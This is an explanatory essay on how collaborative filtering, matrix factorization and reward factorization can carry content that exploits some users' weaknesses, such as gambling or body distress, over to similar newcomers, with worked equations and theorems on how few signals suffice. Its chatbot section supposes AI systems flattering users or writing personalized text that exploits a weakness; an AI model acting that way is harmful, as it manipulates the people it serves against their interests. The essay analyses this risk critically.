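# How collaborative filtering carries what exploits some users over to similar new ones

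## What collaborative filtering is, and what counts as exploiting a person

Collaborative filtering predicts how a person will respond to something by using the responses of other people with similar histories. Shops, streaming services and social media use it in recommender systems, the software that selects which few of many items a person sees. Suppose a new user of a short-video app scrolls past most clips but lingers on three, which show a woman weighing out her day's food, a body before and after a diet, and advice on skipping breakfast. The app then fills the feed with whatever kept earlier users who lingered on the same three clips watching. The new user gets training plans if those earlier users were mostly amateur athletes, but if many of them were distressed about their bodies, the new user gets what kept distressed people watching. The computation is the same in both cases, and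 nobody at the company has to label any users as distressed.

The case is invented, but its steps follow TikTok's description of its For You feed. New users who skip the menu of interests start with a general selection of popular videos. Their first likes, comments and replays trigger an early round of recommendations, and TikTok treats watching a longer video to the end as a strong sign of interest. It may also recommend a video because people with similar interests responded well to it. A signal is one observed response, such as a click or a few seconds of viewing. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the app records watch time to the millisecond, so a person produces signals without pressing anything.

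### From a table of responses to a feed

Collaborative filtering predicts the missing entries in a table that has a row for every user and a column for every item. Each cell holds that user's response to that item, and nearly all the cells are empty. The 100 million film ratings that Netflix published in 2006 came from half a million customers and a catalogue of about 18,000 titles, which leaves roughly 99 cells in 100 blank. Individual rows can still be long. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan (2023) calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, generates more than half a million records.

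The oldest way to guess a newcomer's missing responses uses neighbours, the users whose rows in the table most resemble the newcomer's on the videos both have seen. The software averages the neighbours' responses to a video the newcomer hasn't seen, giving closer matches more weight. It can also use the table to compare items, treating two as alike if the same people responded to both, whatever the items contain. Online shops were using this second method by the early 2000s for recommendations such as "Customers who bought this also bought that".

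But comparing whole rows is slow, and it can miss what two people have in common if they haven't watched any of the same videos. An embedding avoids both problems. It is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item, like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions, where users lie near the items likely to hold their attention. Matrix factorization, the technique that won out in Netflix's prize contest based on its ratings, computes these lists from the table alone. Multiplying a user's numbers by an item's gives the predicted response. Narayanan explains this with a simplified example in which every video is funny, informative or both, and every user likes one or both of those qualities. An algorithm that receives only the users' reactions can recover two hidden qualities that explain those reactions, without needing labels for the qualities.

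Because these numbers have no names, the method can pick up a human weakness without alerting an engineer. If a habit of chasing gambling losses shapes enough of what people do, it can become one of the numbers or be spread across several. Something similar seems to have happened with race. In 2018, Black users of Netflix complained that the service was choosing thumbnails for them by race, in some cases showing minor Black characters from a film with a mostly white cast. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask customers about race. Narayanan sees no contradiction, since viewing history reflects race well enough for an algorithm to reconstruct the category, or something close to it, as a by-product. This explanation isn't based on an inspection of Netflix's model, but it is hard to see what in the method would have prevented this.

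Plain matrix factorization doesn't scale to billions of posts, so the big social platforms compute their embeddings with neural networks, but the logic is the same. In the documentation of its For You feed, X (2026) describes one network that turns a user's history into an embedding, a second that does the same for each post, and a search for the posts that match best. The company says it has removed every hand-made feature and relies on a model to determine relevance from the record of likes, replies and shares. Outsiders can study this design but not what the working system has learned from its users. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) pointed out that the January release left out the trained parameters and the training data. The trained model that X added in May is a much smaller version.

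All of this requires some data in the user's row. Cold start is the problem of making predictions for a user about whom there are few or no signals. Platforms start with popular items, a question about interests, or the user's age, language and location, though demographic facts quickly become less important as behaviour accumulates. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026), a study of recommenders that produce item identifiers much as a language model produces words, concludes that descriptions of content cannot replace the pattern of who responded to what. A new user's first signals therefore carry unusual weight, because they determine which other users' histories shape the new user's recommendations. Experiments are needed to establish how few signals are enough.

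### The target

Most social platforms train their software to predict engagement, which Narayanan defines as any score built only from a user's moment-to-moment actions. They use engagement because nobody can measure how one post affects a user's life or next year's revenue, but every post in a feed produces some evidence of whether the user engaged. The choice of action matters. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, but this led to widespread clickbait thumbnails, so it switched to expected watch time. X predicts fifteen actions and combines the predictions into a weighted score, which a predicted block, mute or report lowers.

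So the score rarely depends on engagement alone. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on recommendation and authenticity, reproduces a simplified scoring rule in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like, and a post that is almost certainly clickbait loses as many points as an almost certain share would add. But these corrections adjust a score that is still based on predicting what people will do next.

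Collaborative filtering doesn't predict any one person's behavior very well. By Narayanan's figures, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that most platforms recommend, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. It is accurate in aggregate, at matching niche material to the group of people who may be receptive to it.

### Exploits, vulnerabilities and tastes

An exploit is an input that uses a person's weakness to reliably get the response an optimiser is rewarded for, against the person's interests or considered wishes. (An optimiser is any process, human or automatic, that adjusts what it presents to raise a score.) Engagement rates are low, so "reliably" here means only often enough to make the input worth showing. An input that raises the response in some group from one person in a hundred to five meets that standard, even though ninety-five ignore it.

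A vulnerability is a lasting trait or passing state that makes a person unusually open to some exploit. Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023) make this distinction between traits and states in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*. They call people vulnerable when their psychological characteristics, permanent or momentary, make it particularly hard for them to choose autonomously with the consequences in view. In their examples, in-game purchases exploit low impulse control, online gambling exploits the risk-taking that can come with bipolar disorder, and an endless run of bad news exploits constant worry. The setting matters because someone whom a casino could ruin may be safe in a shoe shop, and no single behaviour marks a person as vulnerable in general.

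The mechanics of exploiting a user hardly differ from those of serving ordinary taste. Strümke and colleagues compare a user who gets ever more specific taco recipes with a depressed user who engages more with sad and hopeless material and so gets more of it. Both feeds are working as designed. The taco feed is harmless, while the other might deepen the user's illness even as engagement rises, though Strümke and colleagues offer this as a possibility and did not measure it. The difference lies in whether the user's response depends on a weakness and whether it goes against their interests or considered wishes. The table doesn't record either of these. They also can't be inferred from the strength of attraction, since people love their hobbies, or from subject matter, since a therapist may watch hours of the same bleak videos for work.

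This definition doesn't require intent. Strümke and colleagues argue that exploitation can arise automatically, once a vulnerable state becomes tied to the quantity a system maximises, whereas philosophers who write about online manipulation usually have in mind a hidden influence that serves a manipulator's ends. The definition also counts a gambler who loses the rent every month as exploited, even if the gambler insists on being happy with that, because harm to the gambler's interests is enough. Some readers will find this paternalistic.

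### What a response leaves out

Brown gives the fullest account of why people's behaviour differs from their considered wishes. Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, what people spontaneously want, from second-order desires, what they want to want. An addict who longs to quit wants the drug but also wants not to want it. Brown also draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observed choices don't reveal preferences. Someone watching a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned pleasure or feeling ashamed of having bought another packet.

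Brown applies this to a user who skips one video and stops for twelve seconds at the next. The system would record the same twelve seconds in each of six cases. The user may enjoy such videos and want more, or may have found this one merely eye-catching and have no preference between the two. The user may think the video was a waste of time and would have preferred the previous one, or may think both were a waste and want something else. The user may have hated the video and watched it anyway, or may not have watched it at all because their spouse started talking.

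People seem to have wishes that their behaviour contradicts. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who offered participants limits on phone use that were hard to override. Although they weren't paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

Still, Brown's conclusion that second-order preferences cannot be inferred from behavioural data is probably too strong. The six viewers' behaviour would diverge over time. The distracted one won't stop at the next such video, and the one who hated it may press "not interested", an action that X's model predicts. Setting a screen-time limit is also behaviour. But a single signal reveals very little about these preferences, many users see no point in the available controls, and an engagement target doesn't reward a system for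 distinguishing time users are glad they spent from time they regret.

A gap between what a platform optimises and what its users care about isn't exploitation by itself. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, argue that the two correlate only weakly, and they would rather have systems serve what people would want with more information and more time to think. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence tying recommender systems to concrete harms was weak and speculative. Calling something an exploit takes evidence of a weakness in the user as well as of a mismatch, so an eye-catching video that wastes twelve seconds doesn't qualify.

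### Universal, shared and individual-specific exploits

Some exploits require more knowledge of the target than others. A universal exploit works on nearly everyone, so it requires no knowledge of the person. Among the closest everyday examples is a video that promises a reveal, then delays it until the last second with a minute of padding.

A shared exploit works on anyone who shows a certain pattern of behaviour. For example, a bookmaker might offer customers a free bet in the hour after a heavy loss. Most customers delete the offer, but those who bet more after losing than after winning tend to take it. The bookmaker can recognise a new customer of this kind from the sequence of their stakes.

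An individual-specific exploit works on one person and cannot be predicted from other people's data. For example, a man who refuses every other salesman might give in to one who happens to use his dead grandmother's nickname for him. His sister could have predicted this, but nobody could have predicted it from data about strangers.

Collaborative filtering can reuse exploits that fail on most people, without anyone having to discover them anew for each victim. Public argument tends to skip this case and consider only exploits that work on everyone or are specific to one person. In a forum exchange under the title *Misalignment harms can be caused by low intelligence systems*, one side holds that if some content worked on all humans, a very simple program could find it, such as a multi-armed bandit, which tries options in turn and shifts towards whichever works best. The other side replies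 that finding or making such content would almost certainly take a complex model, possibly starting afresh for each susceptible person.

The border between shared and individual-specific susceptibilities also depends on whose data a platform has and what it records. A susceptibility that looks unique among a thousand users may be shared by ten thousand people among a billion, and a platform that records only clicks will miss patterns that watch time would expose.

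### Why other people stand in for repeated trials

Suppose an optimiser tried to find whatever works best on one particular woman, using her responses alone. It couldn't test most of the options, since platforms hold billions of posts and she would see only a few hundred thousand even in four years of daily use. A deeper obstacle is what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. van Buuren, in *Problem of causal inference*, illustrates it with a patient, Joyce, who has the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have died within one year of a new operation, but nobody will ever observe that, because she can't have both treatments. Similarly, a platform that shows the woman one video late on a Tuesday evening never learns how she would have responded to another at that moment.

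The optimiser can show her the other video a minute later, but that counts as the same test only under two assumptions listed in the *Summary* of an online statistics course. Temporal stability means that her response doesn't depend on when the trial happens, and causal transience means that the first trial doesn't affect the second. A lamp satisfies both well enough, but a person may get tired or bored, see through a trick the second time, or acquire a taste for it. Each trial changes her a little, and no one can copy her or return her to her earlier state.

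The solution is to use data from other people. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causality*, stress that causal conclusions require observing multiple units, because each unit yields at most one of its possible outcomes. If a million users whose early behaviour resembles the woman's are each shown one video picked at random from a thousand candidates, every video gets about a thousand viewers. An ordinary video might hold 1% of its viewers, or ten people, while another holds 5%, or fifty, a difference too large to put down to luck. When the woman arrives and lingers on a few clips, the system shows her the video that performed best in those million trials, even though she took no part in them.

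The substitution is only partial. It also needs a third assumption from the same list, unit homogeneity, which is the assumption that the people being compared would respond alike. Random trials can rely on a weaker assumption, but they measure a group average, which can hide members who react in opposite ways. Platforms also don't show videos at random, apart from some deliberate exploration, so a clip's earlier viewers are people the software had already picked for it. The similarity between users is also based on everyday clips, and two people can both like cooking videos and football when only one of them would keep gambling to win back a loss.

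Similar users' records can help predict whether a new user likes tacos, but whether they can also help predict what will exploit that user is an empirical question. The answer depends on whether people who match on a few early signals also give in to the same things noticeably more often than people drawn at random, and on how much of a person's susceptibility can't be predicted from anyone else's record.

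## How a factor model scores a person it has barely seen

Matrix factorization splits every response in the table into five parts:

*response = overall mean + item effect + user effect + (user embedding · item embedding) + residual*

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) illustrates the first three with a customer called Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average rating across all films is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe, a critical viewer, gives 0.3 stars less than the average customer. The prediction before accounting for Joe's taste is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

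The fourth term accounts for taste. The dot means multiplying the first number in Joe's embedding by the first number in the film's, the second by the second and so on, then adding the results. If quirky films have a high second number and Joe's is high too, the predictions for him on quirky films go up. The residual is the gap between the prediction and what Joe did.

The user effect raises or lowers all of Joe's predictions by the same amount, so it never changes which film ranks highest for him. It matters when a company compares customers with each other, as a bookmaker might when deciding who gets a free bet.

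### Fitting the numbers

Nobody types in the embeddings. Training starts from arbitrary values and looks for the ones that make this sum, taken over all known responses, as small as possible:

*Σ (r − μ − bᵢ − bᵤ − pᵤ·qᵢ)² + λ(‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖² + bᵤ² + bᵢ²)*

Here *r* is a response, *μ* the overall mean, *bᵢ* and *bᵤ* the item and user effects, and *pᵤ* and *qᵢ* the embeddings of the user and the item. The first part is the squared error. The second, called regularization, penalizes large numbers, and the constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, someone with three ratings could get an extreme embedding that reproduces those three perfectly but makes very inaccurate predictions for everything else.

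Gradient descent and alternating least squares are two common ways to find the minimum. Gradient descent goes through the ratings one at a time. If Joe liked a film more than predicted, his embedding and the film's each move a small step towards the other. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, used a step size of 0.005 on the Netflix data, with *λ* at 0.02. Alternating least squares holds the item embeddings fixed and solves exactly for the users, then holds the users fixed and solves for the items, and repeats. While the items stay fixed, each user's solution is independent of every other user's, so adding a new user takes little computation.

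### Where an exploit would show up

These terms correspond fairly well to the three kinds of exploit. This is an interpretation of the equation, which Koren and colleagues applied to films and which does not distinguish an exploit from a good film. A universal exploit will have a large item effect, and a shared one will show up in the product of the embeddings. An individual-specific exploit ends up in the part of the residual that would recur if the same person met the same item again under the same conditions. The rest of the residual is noise, such as the seconds that pass because someone nearby started talking.

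How the model divides a video's effect between these terms depends on which users are in the table, so a "universal" effect is universal only among those users. Suppose a video about winning back gambling losses adds four minutes of viewing for one user in twenty and nothing for the others. Its item effect is then only 0.2 minutes, while the product term should be +3.8 for the susceptible users and −0.2 for everyone else. If the same video is shown on a forum where every member is susceptible, the item effect becomes four minutes and the product term falls to zero, even though the video affects susceptible users just as it did before.

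The number of factors affects how much of a person's taste looks individual rather than shared. When Koren and colleagues plotted the first two factors of the Netflix data, the first ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads, and the second from quirky independent films to mainstream formula films. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* were next to each other on the plot, and only the third factor separated them. In a two-factor model, a preference for one over the other would go into the residual and look like a personal quirk, even though many people share it. The size of the residual is therefore at best an upper limit on what is specific to individuals, because the residual also contains noise and any shared patterns that the model has too few factors or too little data to represent.

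The factors don't have fixed meanings. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out that transforming all the user embeddings and applying the reverse transformation to the items leaves every prediction unchanged. So whether the model represents a gambling habit with one number or several can depend on chance in training.

### Two signals from a newcomer

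Fold-in computes a new user's embedding while the rest of the model stays fixed. It amounts to one step of alternating least squares, carried out for one person. Put the embeddings of the items the newcomer has seen into a matrix *Q*, one row per item. Let *r* be the list of the newcomer's responses after subtracting the overall mean and the item effects. (The newcomer's own user effect is still unknown, so the simplest choice is to set it to zero.) The embedding *p* should minimise

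*‖r − Qp‖² + λ‖p‖²*

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so −2*Qᵀ*(*r* − *Qp*) + 2*λp* = 0. Rearranging gives

*p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀr*

where *Qᵀ* is *Q* with its rows and columns swapped and *I* is the identity matrix. Statisticians know this as ridge regression. With a hundred factors it means solving a hundred linear equations, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

For example, a newcomer to a two-factor model might have seen two clips. The first, about cooking, has the embedding (1, 0), and the second, which shows a body before and after a diet, has (0, 1). The newcomer's responses, in minutes with the averages removed, are −0.2 and +0.8. With *λ* = 0.25, *QᵀQ* + *λI* is 1.25 times the identity matrix, so the formula divides each response by 1.25 and gives *p* = (−0.16, 0.64).

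A video about fasting that the newcomer hasn't seen has the embedding (0.2, 1.5) and no average effect. The predicted response is 0.2 × (−0.16) + 1.5 × 0.64, or about +0.93 minutes, which is higher than either response the newcomer has given. A ranking by popularity would not favor this video, since it holds the average user no longer than any other. The newcomer supplied only two numbers. The 1.5 comes from earlier users, because those who were drawn to the diet clip were drawn even more strongly to the fasting video. The arithmetic is the same for any purpose, and researchers have also used collaborative filtering to choose messages that help smokers quit.

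In a Bayesian reading of the formula, *λ* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of each factor across the population. Suppose that each factor has a variance of 1 before the newcomer does anything, and that the noise in a response has a variance of 0.25, so *λ* = 0.25, as above. After the two signals, the variance of each factor falls by 80%, to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2.

The prediction for the fasting video is still quite uncertain. With noise included, the predicted response has a standard deviation of about 0.84 minutes, so the newcomer has roughly an 86% chance of watching for longer than average. That is more than enough for a feed, because a wrong guess leads to only one skipped video.

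The example favours the method because there are only two factors and each clip measures a different one. If both clips had the embedding (0, 1), the variance of the second factor would fall by 89% and that of the first wouldn't fall at all. In a model with a hundred factors, two signals leave the uncertainty unchanged in at least 98 independent directions, which is why theorems about how many signals are needed depend on the number of factors. But an optimiser doesn't need to estimate every factor. If susceptibility to some exploit lies mostly along one direction, one or two signals along that direction may be enough, even if the system can predict little about the newcomer's taste in music. The calculation also assumes that the newcomer's responses are correlated in the same way as those of earlier users.

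### What the product term added at Netflix

The Netflix contest produced good measurements of how much each term contributes, at least for films. Contestants measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. RMSE is in stars, and lower is better. The figures below come from Koren and Bell and from Koren's *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009), except those for the two simplest predictors, which come from lecture slides by Althoff (2021).

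| Prediction based on | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1.1296 |
| Each film's average | 1.0533 |
| Film and user effects | 0.9799 |
| Netflix's own system at the time | 0.9514 |
| Film and user effects, adjusted for time and for how many films the user rated that day | 0.9278 |
| Film and user effects plus the product term, 10 factors | 0.9140 |
| The same with 200 factors | 0.9009 |
| 200 factors plus the list of films the user chose to rate | 0.8911 |
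| The same, with changes over time | 0.8799 |
| Needed for the grand prize | 0.8563 |

Adding the product term to a model with only film and user effects lowered the error from 0.9799 to 0.9009, about 8%. The first ten factors accounted for more than four fifths of that reduction. In terms of squared error, film and user effects explain about 25% of the variation in ratings, the product term explains another 12%, and 64% remains unexplained.

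The 200-factor model's 12 per cent advantage depends on what it is compared with. Koren reached an RMSE of 0.9278 without any product term, which cuts that advantage to about a third. Most of Koren's improvement came from counting how many films a customer had rated on the same day. Koren guesses that people who rate in bulk do so long after watching, and that some films are remembered mainly by people who loved them. But such averages, however refined, can't produce personal recommendations. The product term gives different people different lists, and Koren and Bell cite evidence that small gains in RMSE can noticeably improve the few items at the top.

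None of this measures people's weaknesses. A star rating is a judgment that someone chose to make about a film, usually after seeing it, whereas a gambler may regret the seconds they spend on a betting video. People's weaknesses could follow shared patterns more or less closely than their taste in films does. An average over all users would be a poor way to find out, because if a better model cut the squared error by a full point for one user in a hundred, the overall RMSE would fall only from 0.901 to about 0.895. The Netflix customers also weren't newcomers, since they had rated 208 films each on average, although the test set gave extra weight to people who rated little.

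Changes over time matter because a vulnerability can be temporary. Koren and Bell found that the ratings a customer gives on a single day tend to cluster around one value, perhaps because of the customer's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another household member using the account. A model that allowed for such shifts did better with ten factors (0.8971) than the static model did with two hundred, so part of what looks like noise in a static model is a temporary condition of the person. But the model couldn't forecast these shifts. It used the daily corrections to clean up past data, and set them to zero for any day without ratings from that customer.

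### Embeddings computed from recent actions

Current systems can respond to a user's temporary state because they recompute the user's embedding from recent actions. The Netflix work already used a simple version of this. In the model that scored 0.8911, each film has a second embedding, and the user's embedding includes the sum of these over all the films the user has rated, divided by the square root of the number of those films. The sum is the same whether the user gave a film one star or five, since it uses only the choice to rate the film, which was informative on its own.

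A two-tower model replaces the sum with two neural networks, one for users and one for items, like those in X's For You feed. It scores an item by the dot product of the two embeddings. A newcomer's shorter history goes through the same network as everyone else's. Training on millions of other histories has already fixed how that network turns a few actions into an embedding, so the system doesn't need to solve the ridge equation.

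Sequence models also use the order of actions. In a table of users and items, a customer who raises the stakes after every loss can look the same as one who raises them after every win, if both place the same bets overall. A sequence model that receives wins and losses along with the stakes can tell them apart after a few rounds. Recommenders that generate item identifiers directly may have no separate user embedding to inspect.

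The five terms are harder to separate in such systems. A network can encode an item's popularity in its embedding, and it can combine signals in ways that a sum of products can't, for example by scoring a diet clip differently at 3 a.m. than at noon. The 80% figure doesn't apply to these systems either.

### Chatbots and shared reward functions

Companies that train chatbots have usually used something closer to the item effect alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a single reward model learns from everyone's comparisons to score the preferred answers higher, and the chatbot is then trained to give answers that score well. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that if 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the chatbot will learn to be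 direct with everybody. A chatbot trained on such a score is also mostly limited to universal exploits, such as flattery that most raters reward.

Reward factorization uses the product term again. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the film-rating model, but a table can't have a column for every text a chatbot might write. It therefore uses a neural network that gives any answer a handful of scores, one for each shared reward function. The method represents each user as a list of weights, and the user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its scores. For a new user, it keeps the network fixed and fits only the weights.

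This is fold-in with a different kind of signal. The user picks one of two answers, *y₁* and *y₂*, to the same question, so logistic regression takes the place of least squares:

*P(user prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ(y₁) − φ(y₂))))*

Here *w* is the list of weights and *φ* is the list of scores. A user effect would cancel out, because it would add the same amount to both answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method of this type on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer chose between two answers on 30 questions, and the researchers used the first 15 choices to fit the weights. On the other 15 questions, the volunteers preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The shared reward functions came from simulated users, played by language models with assigned tastes such as a liking for short or long answers. The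 study is small and the tastes are matters of style, but it shows that a model trained on simulated users can adapt to real people after 15 choices.

With simulated users, five answers from each user were enough to beat a standard reward model. Another comparison used a dataset in which participants had written instructions for how a chatbot should behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 62% of the time, while responses based on just five choices beat them 77% of the time. A language model judged the responses, so this may not hold for people. If it does, a system could learn more about what people respond to from a few of their choices than from what they say they want.

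The method also chooses its questions, each time presenting the pair of answers about which the current weights leave the most doubt. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. In the worked example above, if the newcomer had seen only the diet clip, the next test would be something like the cooking clip. A feed could do the same by occasionally showing a clip to learn from the person's response.

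Later papers refine the first guess about a new user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains the starting values of the weights so that a few answers are enough to adjust them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a probability distribution that narrows with every answer, as in the Bayesian reading of ridge regression. It computes a new user's weights in a single pass through a network and reports better predictions than earlier methods on three benchmarks. Under its rule for combining answers, once the network has assigned a degree of certainty to each answer, the distribution narrows by the same amount whether the answers agree or contradict each other.

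Matrix factorization can't give a film or video in a feed an embedding until it has an audience, but a reward network can score a chatbot's text before anyone has read it. The system of Shenfeld and colleagues steers the chatbot towards texts with a high personal score. If one of the shared reward functions happened to capture a weakness, such a system could write new material that exploits it for anyone whose weights favoured that function. None of these papers examined this possibility. The functions that Shenfeld and colleagues could interpret concerned things like formality and length, and Gârbacea notes that reward models are least certain about texts unlike those they were trained on, so the text with the highest score may not get the predicted response.

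Gârbacea considers psychological manipulation a real danger of personalization, but a manageable one as long as some safety limits apply to every user. Such limits should work best against material that harms people in general. Advice on skipping breakfast is harmless to most readers, so a rule based only on the text would probably allow it.

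## How many signals are needed, and when similar people react differently

Fold-in produces an embedding from any number of signals, even one, but the formula doesn't show how many are enough for good recommendations. Bresler, Chen and Shah (2014), in *A Latent Source Model for Online Collaborative Filtering*, worked this out for a simplified service with *n* users, *m* items and *k* equally common types of user. Users of the same type have the same probability of liking any given item. At each step the software recommends one item to each user, who responds with a like or a dislike, and it never recommends the same item to the same user twice.

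Software that can't recommend the same item to a user twice needs other people's data, because testing an item on someone uses up the only chance to recommend it to them. Allowing a few repeats hardly helps. In *Blocked Collaborative Bandits* (2023), the number of repeats allowed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and software that learns about each user separately still makes mistakes at a nearly constant rate.

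### The latent source theorem

The theorem of Bresler and colleagues has two conditions. The first limits the noise by requiring that, for every user and item, the probability of a like differ from one half by at least Δ. The second limits how similar users of different types can be. Each probability *p* is rescaled to 2*p* − 1, which runs from −1 for a certain dislike to +1 for a certain like. The similarity of two users is the average, over all items, of the product of their rescaled values. This average is at least 4Δ² for two users of the same type. For two users of different types, it must be no more than 4γΔ², for some γ below 1.

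Given enough users, the software then needs a learning period of *T₀* steps. Call an item likable if the user has a better than even chance of liking it. At any later step *T*, as long as likable items remain, the expected share of likable items among all recommendations so far is at least

*(1 − T₀/T)(1 − δ)*

where δ is a shortfall chosen in advance. A recommender that knew everybody's tastes would score 1, so the result is near-optimal once *T* is much larger than *T₀*. Up to constant factors, the number of users must be at least *km* log(1/δ) + (4/δ)^(1/α), and the learning period is

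*T₀ = [log(km/(Δδ)) / (Δ⁴(1 − γ)²)]^(1/(1 − α)) + (4/δ)^(1/α)*

The constant α, between 0 and 4/7, sets how quickly the software cuts back on exploration. When α is close to 0, the learning period grows nearly in proportion to log(*km*).

The number of signals needed per person grows very slowly as items are added, because it depends on their logarithm. With 1,024 types, going from a million items to a trillion multiplies log(*km*) by only about 1.7. But the theorem describes growth and doesn't give a usable count. If users give their type's typical answer 75% of the time, Δ is 0.25, and dividing by Δ⁴ multiplies the logarithm by 256. With α = ½ and δ = 0.1, the last term alone comes to 1,600 steps.

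Bresler and colleagues also simulated a service with real ratings from Netflix and from MovieLens, a film-recommendation site. Their method beat two earlier ones. However, they used only the 200 most active users and the 500 most-rated films in each dataset, and they admit that these don't represent the rest.

### Who bears the cost of discovery

The algorithm explores in two ways. In joint exploration, everyone gets the next item from a single shuffled list, so that the software can compare any two users' responses to the same items. Users who agree on enough of these items count as neighbours. In random exploration, each user gets an arbitrary new item, so that every item eventually reaches some users of every type. At all other steps, each user gets the new item that the largest share of their neighbours liked. With α = ½ and a million users, step 100 has a one in ten chance of being joint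 exploration and a one in a thousand chance of being random exploration. Chen and Shah (2018) explain in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* that for this to work, most of the neighbours the software finds must belong to the user's own type.

The number of steps needed to compare users grows logarithmically. Trying every item on every type of user takes a population that grows with *km*, where *k* is the number of types and *m* is the number of items. For 1,024 types and a million items, that is about a billion people. Each person therefore contributes relatively few signals, and most of the trial and error needed to find out what works is spread across the population.

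The algorithm in *Regret Bounds and Regimes of Optimality for User-User and Item-Item Collaborative Filtering* (Bresler and Karzand, 2019) needs fewer users because it stops trying new items on a type of user once it has enough liked ones to recommend. The paper also proves a lower limit, for any algorithm, on regret, which is the expected number of disliked recommendations per user. Suppose there are *n* users of *k* types, and the items have nothing in common with each other. Regret then rises by about one half per step, no better than guessing, until a user has responded to roughly log₂ *k* items. After that it must still rise by about *k*/(2*n*) per step, because the first person of each type to see a new item is equally likely to like or dislike it. With 1,024 types and a million users, each user dislikes about one in every 2,000 recommendations at this stage. *Optimal Algorithms for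 Latent Bandits with Cluster Structure* (2023) finds that sharing information between users reduces regret similarly. Without sharing, the total regret in its model grows with the number of users times the number of items.

These papers count dislikes as the harm, which makes sense for films. When an exploit fails, the user only skips a video. One that succeeds may cost the user a month's rent and gives the software something to show everyone else of that type. If a type has a thousand members and their responses are free of noise, one person's loss is enough to expose the other 999. Someone who joins later is equally exposed, since the software has already tried the items and only has to work out the newcomer's type.

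### Counting answers

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely types of user, and the software can always find a clip that half of the remaining types like. Each noiseless answer rules out half of the remaining types, so ten answers identify the user's type, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

If each answer is right only 75% of the time, it carries much less information:

*1 − H(0.25) = 1 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.19 bits*

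Here *H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the answer. Identifying the type takes ten bits, so identifying it almost with certainty takes an average of at least 10 / 0.189, or about 53, answers. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes a method that comes close to this kind of limit when searching a very long ordered list.

Guarantees for practical algorithms are much weaker. With a million users and a quarter of responses flipped, Bresler and Karzand's guarantee requires 957 items per user, partly because their algorithm picks the items at random and has to sort every user correctly.

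But an exploit rarely depends on the exact type. Suppose 64 of the 1,024 types share a weakness, so one newcomer in 16 has it, and 75% of these people linger on a certain kind of clip, compared with 25% of everyone else. Each time a newcomer lingers, the odds that they have the weakness triple, from 1:15 to 3:15, 9:15 and then 27:15. After three such clips, the probability is 64%. Only 42% of susceptible people would linger all three times, so the test misses many of them, but a feed can keep testing. Auditors have used test accounts to measure how quickly TikTok's feed adapts. The calculation treats the three responses as independent, which is optimistic for clips on the same subject.

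### People and weaknesses that matching misses

Researchers call users who fit no type grey sheep, though they disagree on the definition. *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) applies the term to users who are unlike the majority, and *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022) applies it to those who don't consistently agree or disagree with any group. According to *A session-based song recommendation approach involving user characterization* (2020), large numbers of grey sheep can make recommendations worse for everyone else.

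Being a grey sheep only partly protects a user from shared exploits. Bresler and Karzand also analysed the case where nearly every user is a type of their own. The software can still learn which items go together, because people who have responded to both tend to like both or neither. It then tests one item from each group on each person. A man who watches opera, model railways and slot machines may have no neighbours, but the software needs to show him only one slot-machine clip to test whether he'd watch the rest.

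A rare weakness can be missing from the model even when it is in the data. A model with few factors keeps the patterns that reduce the total error most, and a pattern that involves few people or items hardly affects that total. Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, measured this effect using principal component analysis, a close relative of matrix factorization, on data from 1,867 users of the music service LastFM and 1,529 artists. Halving the error took an average of 78 components for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. For one singer, Claudia Leitte, it took more than 1,000 components to bring the error below 20% of its initial value.

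A service that kept 100 factors would lose most of this information about unpopular artists, and presumably about equally rare weaknesses. Liu and colleagues propose giving less popular items more weight to make the model fairer to them. This would probably also make rare weaknesses easier to exploit.

The theorem also assumes that people never change type. A vulnerability that lasts one bad evening may be over before the software has 53 answers. Software that uses only the latest signals detects the change sooner but has less evidence. The delay matters less if three revealing clips are enough, since a user can watch them in a couple of minutes.

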